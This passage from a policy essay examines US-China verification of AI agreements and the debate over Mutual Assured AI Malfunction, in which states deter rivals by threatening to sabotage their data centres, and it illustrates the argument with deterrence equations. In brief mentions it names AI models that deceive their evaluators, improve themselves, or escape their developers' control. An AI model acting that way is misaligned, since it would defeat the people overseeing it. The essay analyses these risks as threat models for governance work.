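The channel was still not working in mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The main AI result of that meeting was an understanding that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described it on 20 November. In the same week, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

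TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, since Harack and colleagues rate military AI as the hardest area to verify, even after five years of work. The announced results of the September and November meetings include no inspections, chip counts or other means of verification.

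David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues would agree that limits on training can't be verified now, but they disagree with Sacks about the next few years. Verification tools will be ready sooner if governments pay for them. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in that support.

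Chinese officials have spoken warmly about dialogue but said little in public about inspections. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called AI talks with the United States an important pathway and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position would be hard to reconcile with a two-country council. When reporters asked about a new American supply-chain pact, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

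China's own rules let its regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, which is some of the access that a treaty would require. But no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access during training, explains Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). Official Chinese guidance names some of the dangers that worry American laboratories, including models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves. The two countries may therefore agree about the risks well before either admits the other's inspectors.

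Academics have gone further. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. It discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how to develop equipment that both sides could trust. It concludes that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

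Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present situation to their treaty. At an early stage, the two governments would set up a secure communication channel, tell each other in advance about very large training runs, and exchange confidential lists of data centres once a year. The advance notices and the lists need no new hardware. The governments would test ways of verifying chip use only after this stage.

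## Can the threat of sabotage back up verification or replace it?

MIRI's draft treaty permits sabotage only as a last resort, when a government finds a violation and cannot get the council to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a better-known proposal, starts with sabotage and leaves agreements for later. It argues that rival powers will disrupt any project that might give one state dominance through AI, and that this prospect should deter each of them from seeking it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which whoever attacks first can expect a devastating reply. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

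### Why a state might resort to sabotage

Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence. Its developers might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or they might keep control and use it to invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ways to locate nuclear submarines and shoot down missiles, which could leave a rival without a nuclear deterrent. Either outcome would threaten the rival's survival, so the researchers expect it to act first.

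The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become a very large one.

A government might act on this fear even if it is exaggerated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. But they warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is unlikely to reassure a government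 that expects to come second.

The proposal arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project or spoils its results.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

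Several measures are meant to keep the threat under control. Each side would explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States would also build large data centres far from cities, as they once did with missile silos. A physical attack would then kill fewer civilians, which would make the threat of one more credible.

States would also agree not to fortify their data centres. This follows the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and perhaps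 off-switches that the rivals control jointly. They expect the stand-off to last for years rather than decades.

### The condition for deterrence

Deterrence works if a state that considers racing for dominance expects to lose more than it would gain. In symbols,

d × s × L > G

where d is the chance that a rival detects the project in time, and s is the chance that the rival then attempts sabotage and succeeds. G is the expected gain from racing, compared with holding back, if nobody interferes. L is how much worse off sabotage would leave the racer than success would have.

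Suppose G is 30, L is 100 and s is 50 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate how much depends on detection.

| Chance of detection (d) | Expected loss (d × s × L) | Compared with a gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, perhaps with satellites and spies alone | 15 | Racing pays |
| 60% | 30 | Break-even |
| 90%, perhaps with inspectors and network taps | 45 | Racing does not pay |

Here verification makes an ineffective threat effective, but it can't compensate for unfavourable values of the other terms. If the racer protected its project so well that s fell to 30 per cent, even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 30, the break-even point. If the racer expected a gain of 60, certain detection would not deter it even with s at the original 50 per cent.

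Deterrence also depends on the size of L. If sabotage only destroyed the project, the racer would end up roughly where it would have been had it never started. L would then equal G, and no chance of detection could satisfy the condition, because d × s cannot exceed one. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made essentially this objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics. A state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. To be deterred, the racer must therefore stand to lose something more, such as the money it has already spent or its ordinary AI services, or face some further punishment.

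An economist's model of a pause leads to a similar condition. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have both stopped advancing their AI, one of them six months behind the other. If one catches the other secretly continuing, it restarts its own development, a much milder response than sabotage. In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and getting caught, which brings back the open race, is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds, and getting caught costs 2.2 compared with success. If the response always works, the chance of detection has to be at least

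0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32 per cent

Monitoring good enough to deter a calculating government looks easy to achieve, but it gives little protection against a reckless one, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

Monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on. The countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can catch up with the leader sooner, and the leader has less time to notice. The table shows what would happen in Gan's example if inspectors kept to the rate that was just sufficient at the start.

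| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Chance of detection at the original rate | Monitoring needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 32% | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 24% | 1.4 times |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 17% | 2.1 times |

After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost each country more than it gained from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to nearly 32 months, and doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause would last only 11 months, which is a reason to limit chip production as well as training. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But the time available to respond would shrink regardless of the payoffs, and this would also affect a state that relied on sabotage.

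### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, in many laboratories at once.

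Both false alarms and missed threats would be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a harmless national cloud service and sabotage the project, or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. If each side also feared that the other was about to attack, both would have a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say most projections suggest a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, and they want transparency measures to improve visibility. They are right that the problem isn't unique to MAIM, but d will stay low until somebody builds those measures, and satellites will become less useful as dangerous projects need fewer chips. Nobody can test in advance how long a recursion would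 take. Their answer is therefore a good reason to invest in verification, but only weak support for the claim that deterrence already works.

Even a state with a clear view would need to know what to look for. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, lists seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that represents his own views. Three concern the red line, the point at which a threat takes effect. Reaching the forbidden goal must require crossing the line, others must be able to monitor the line, and the parties must be able to explain it clearly.

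Fully automated AI research does badly on these tests because AI systems take over research gradually, and a model built to write ordinary software may also be good at improving AI. A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The process has already begun, and Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as crucial to building new AI.

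Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Continuing talks could also clarify what each side would consider intolerable.

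The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas a laboratory where AI does 90% of the research may look the same from outside as one where AI does all of it. Vagueness about the response is less of a problem than uncertainty about whether anyone has crossed the line.

Abecassis would set the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors relied on physical readings. For example, they could measure a missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned Soviet model or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can detect a dangerous ability in an AI model before it does harm.

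An early line based on chips would also stop a lot of harmless work, and it would gradually become too loose as algorithms improved. But the two camps are closer on this than their essays suggest, because Hendrycks and Khoja accept that verification could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state that expects sabotage could hide its data centres, protect them or spread the work over many sites, and rebuild whatever it lost. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

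Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects are currently easy to disrupt. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all three would take years and divert resources from the race. A state that did so while refusing to negotiate would also confirm its rivals' suspicions, which could justify stronger action.

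This answers the objection for the largest projects in the next few years. After that, the argument weakens as smaller sites become sufficient and companies improve their security, which they have good reasons to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that they protect their models from terrorists. The same precautions would keep out a rival state's agents, so the rival could not easily tell whether a laboratory was guarding against thieves or preparing a bid for dominance.

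Better protection of AI projects would also remove the mildest responses first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides down. But they warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Even successful sabotage might delay a project only briefly. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to the last good copy of a model. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, and he estimates that it affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In policy exercises he has seen, players acting as the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides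 but didn't stop either.

Here Hendrycks and Khoja judge MAIM by a lower standard. They say it can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because sabotage would signal alarm, make racing more expensive and push developers away from the riskiest methods. They hope to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states have a more verifiable arrangement.

Such a delay could be useful, but it is a different benefit from deterrence. If the racer in the earlier example lost only 20 to sabotage, the expected loss would be at most 20, even if detection and attack were certain to succeed, so racing for a gain of 30 would still make sense. The extra time would help only if governments used it to prepare verification or reach an agreement.

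### Whether anyone would dare

The attacker also has to consider retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI projects. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that if both sides did take the threats seriously, the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

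Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a country would be most likely to take a similar risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race. In their view, sabotage is self-defence against a rival whose pursuit of total dominance is the aggressive act. If both sides understood the escalation ladder, a limited attack would warn the other side and give it a chance to stop. They expect opinion to shift as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

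The essay makes a good case that an unregulated race would be dangerous, but it does not show that open threats of sabotage would make the race safer. A warning works only if the victim notices it and knows who sent it, and secret sabotage is designed to look like an ordinary fault. The threat must also be frightening enough to deter but safe enough that a government would carry it out, and the essay does not resolve this trade-off.

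The trade-off appears even with Gan's milder response. In one version of his model, an open race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than restart its own development, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have reduced that risk.

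Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker and retaliation that was almost certain to succeed. They find that most of these are missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by preventing a project from succeeding, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than by threatening retaliation. They argue that the saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike or be identifiable.

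That removes some items from the list, but it also gives up what made the nuclear stand-off relatively calm. As Mazarr points out, mutual assured destruction depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so attacks on it are also a weak precedent for attacking the United States or China. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's post conceded that nuclear deterrence is much more stable.

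A formal comparison shows another difference. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of acting. If π is 10 per cent, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Doubling the damage roughly doubles that number, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive.

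In the model of the AI race, holding back does not protect a state from disaster, because its rival's AI could cause the same one. Since the state faces the same damage either way, even the prospect of very large damage does not discourage it from racing. The threat of sabotage could restore some deterrence, because sabotage mainly harms the state that races. The effect of shared danger depends on the model, though. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

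### Resilience instead of threats

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would also gather intelligence on the other, avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a desperate attack. He sees no sign that either government currently thinks in MAIM's terms.

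In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favour making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not involve trying to slow AI development.

Both proposals remove much of the temptation to attack first. But they offer little protection if AI progress is sudden, or if the main danger is that a developer loses control of its AI. Some of the resilience measures would also make verification harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, and an inspector who found a hidden data centre would have trouble telling whether it was hidden for protection or to cheat. Other measures, such as stronger walls and backup power, would not cause that problem.

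The leading country could also reduce the fear that leads to preventive attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, using hardware that prevents AI from gaining certain abilities, and setting internal controls on how officials use AI. In the deterrence condition, convincing assurances would lower the expected gain from racing, because a state that felt safe in second place would gain less by coming first.

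### Three jobs for the same threat

Many arguments about MAIM run together three uses of sabotage that need different amounts of verification.

As a **substitute for agreement**, the threat needs no treaty and no inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues say states only have to recognise that their projects are vulnerable. The objections apply most strongly to this version, because each government chooses its own red line and relies on its own spies. The threat might restrain a huge and obvious project, but it could not enforce a limit like 10^24 operations.

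Sabotage has a clearer purpose as a **penalty for breaking an agreement**, because negotiators have already decided what is forbidden and inspectors supply evidence that other governments may accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and colleagues also believe that states will break treaties that nobody backs with force. But the threat would be much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country, and the treaty would presumably be meant mainly for nuclear powers.

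The threat of sabotage is supposed to push states to negotiate by making inspections attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could provide one. Abecassis objects that the argument is circular. To threaten a project credibly, a state has to know that the project has crossed the line, but it may need inspections to find that out. It could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he calls that unprecedented and close to blackmail. A government that opened its data centres under such a threat might also show inspectors as little as possible.

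This circularity is less of a problem for very large data centres, because rivals can already see them. A state could therefore start by demanding inspections at those sites and extend the inspections to others later. Threatening sabotage as a penalty is the most defensible of the three uses, because verification settles most of the factual questions before anyone considers an attack. It also needs the most preparation, since there must first be a treaty to enforce.

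### How inspections could steady the threat or unsettle it

The deterrence condition assumes that rivals leave an innocent state alone. If they might sabotage it by mistake, it gains less from holding back. Suppose f is the chance that a rival wrongly concludes that an innocent state is racing, and that sabotage would cost this state as much as it would cost a racer. The condition becomes

(d − f) × s × L > G

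With the same values as before and a detection chance of 80 per cent, a false-alarm chance of 30 per cent gives

(0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5 × 100 = 25

which is less than the gain of 30, so racing pays. If inspections reduce the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, the result is 37.5 and racing no longer pays. Inspectors can therefore strengthen deterrence without catching a single extra cheat, simply by showing that a busy data centre is serving customers.

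Real violations would probably be rare. In the earlier example of 1,001 sites, only about 8 per cent of single alarms were genuine, so a government that answered every alarm with sabotage would usually hit a site that had broken no rules. Each alarm therefore needs a second check, which inspectors already on site could make much faster than spies.

But inspections could also make an attack more tempting. The chip registers and site lists that prove compliance would double as target lists, and details of a site's power supply, security and repairs would help saboteurs, some of whom might be inspectors.

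Inspectors could also reveal which state is ahead. A government that learned it was two years behind, when it had assumed six months, might sabotage its rival before the gap became permanent, even though the rival had broken no rule. In the condition above, this has the same effect as a false alarm, because a state that keeps the agreement is still sabotaged. More accurate inspections would not help, since the information that caused the attack would be true.

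Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether the site is building a forbidden model. This would hide the size of a lead better than a full report would, but a government that trusted only its own analysts might not accept a yes-or-no answer. Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that such tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

Another way to make the threat safer is to build it into the agreement. Plan A, the scenario for a US-Chinese deal, relies on off-switches that the rival controls or new data centres in third countries, precautions that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. Each side could then destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that a government that felt betrayed could disable the chips without attacking its rival's territory. That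 would make sabotage more likely to work and less likely to start a war. But governments could also act more easily on a false alarm, so they would need reliable inspections before they installed the switches.
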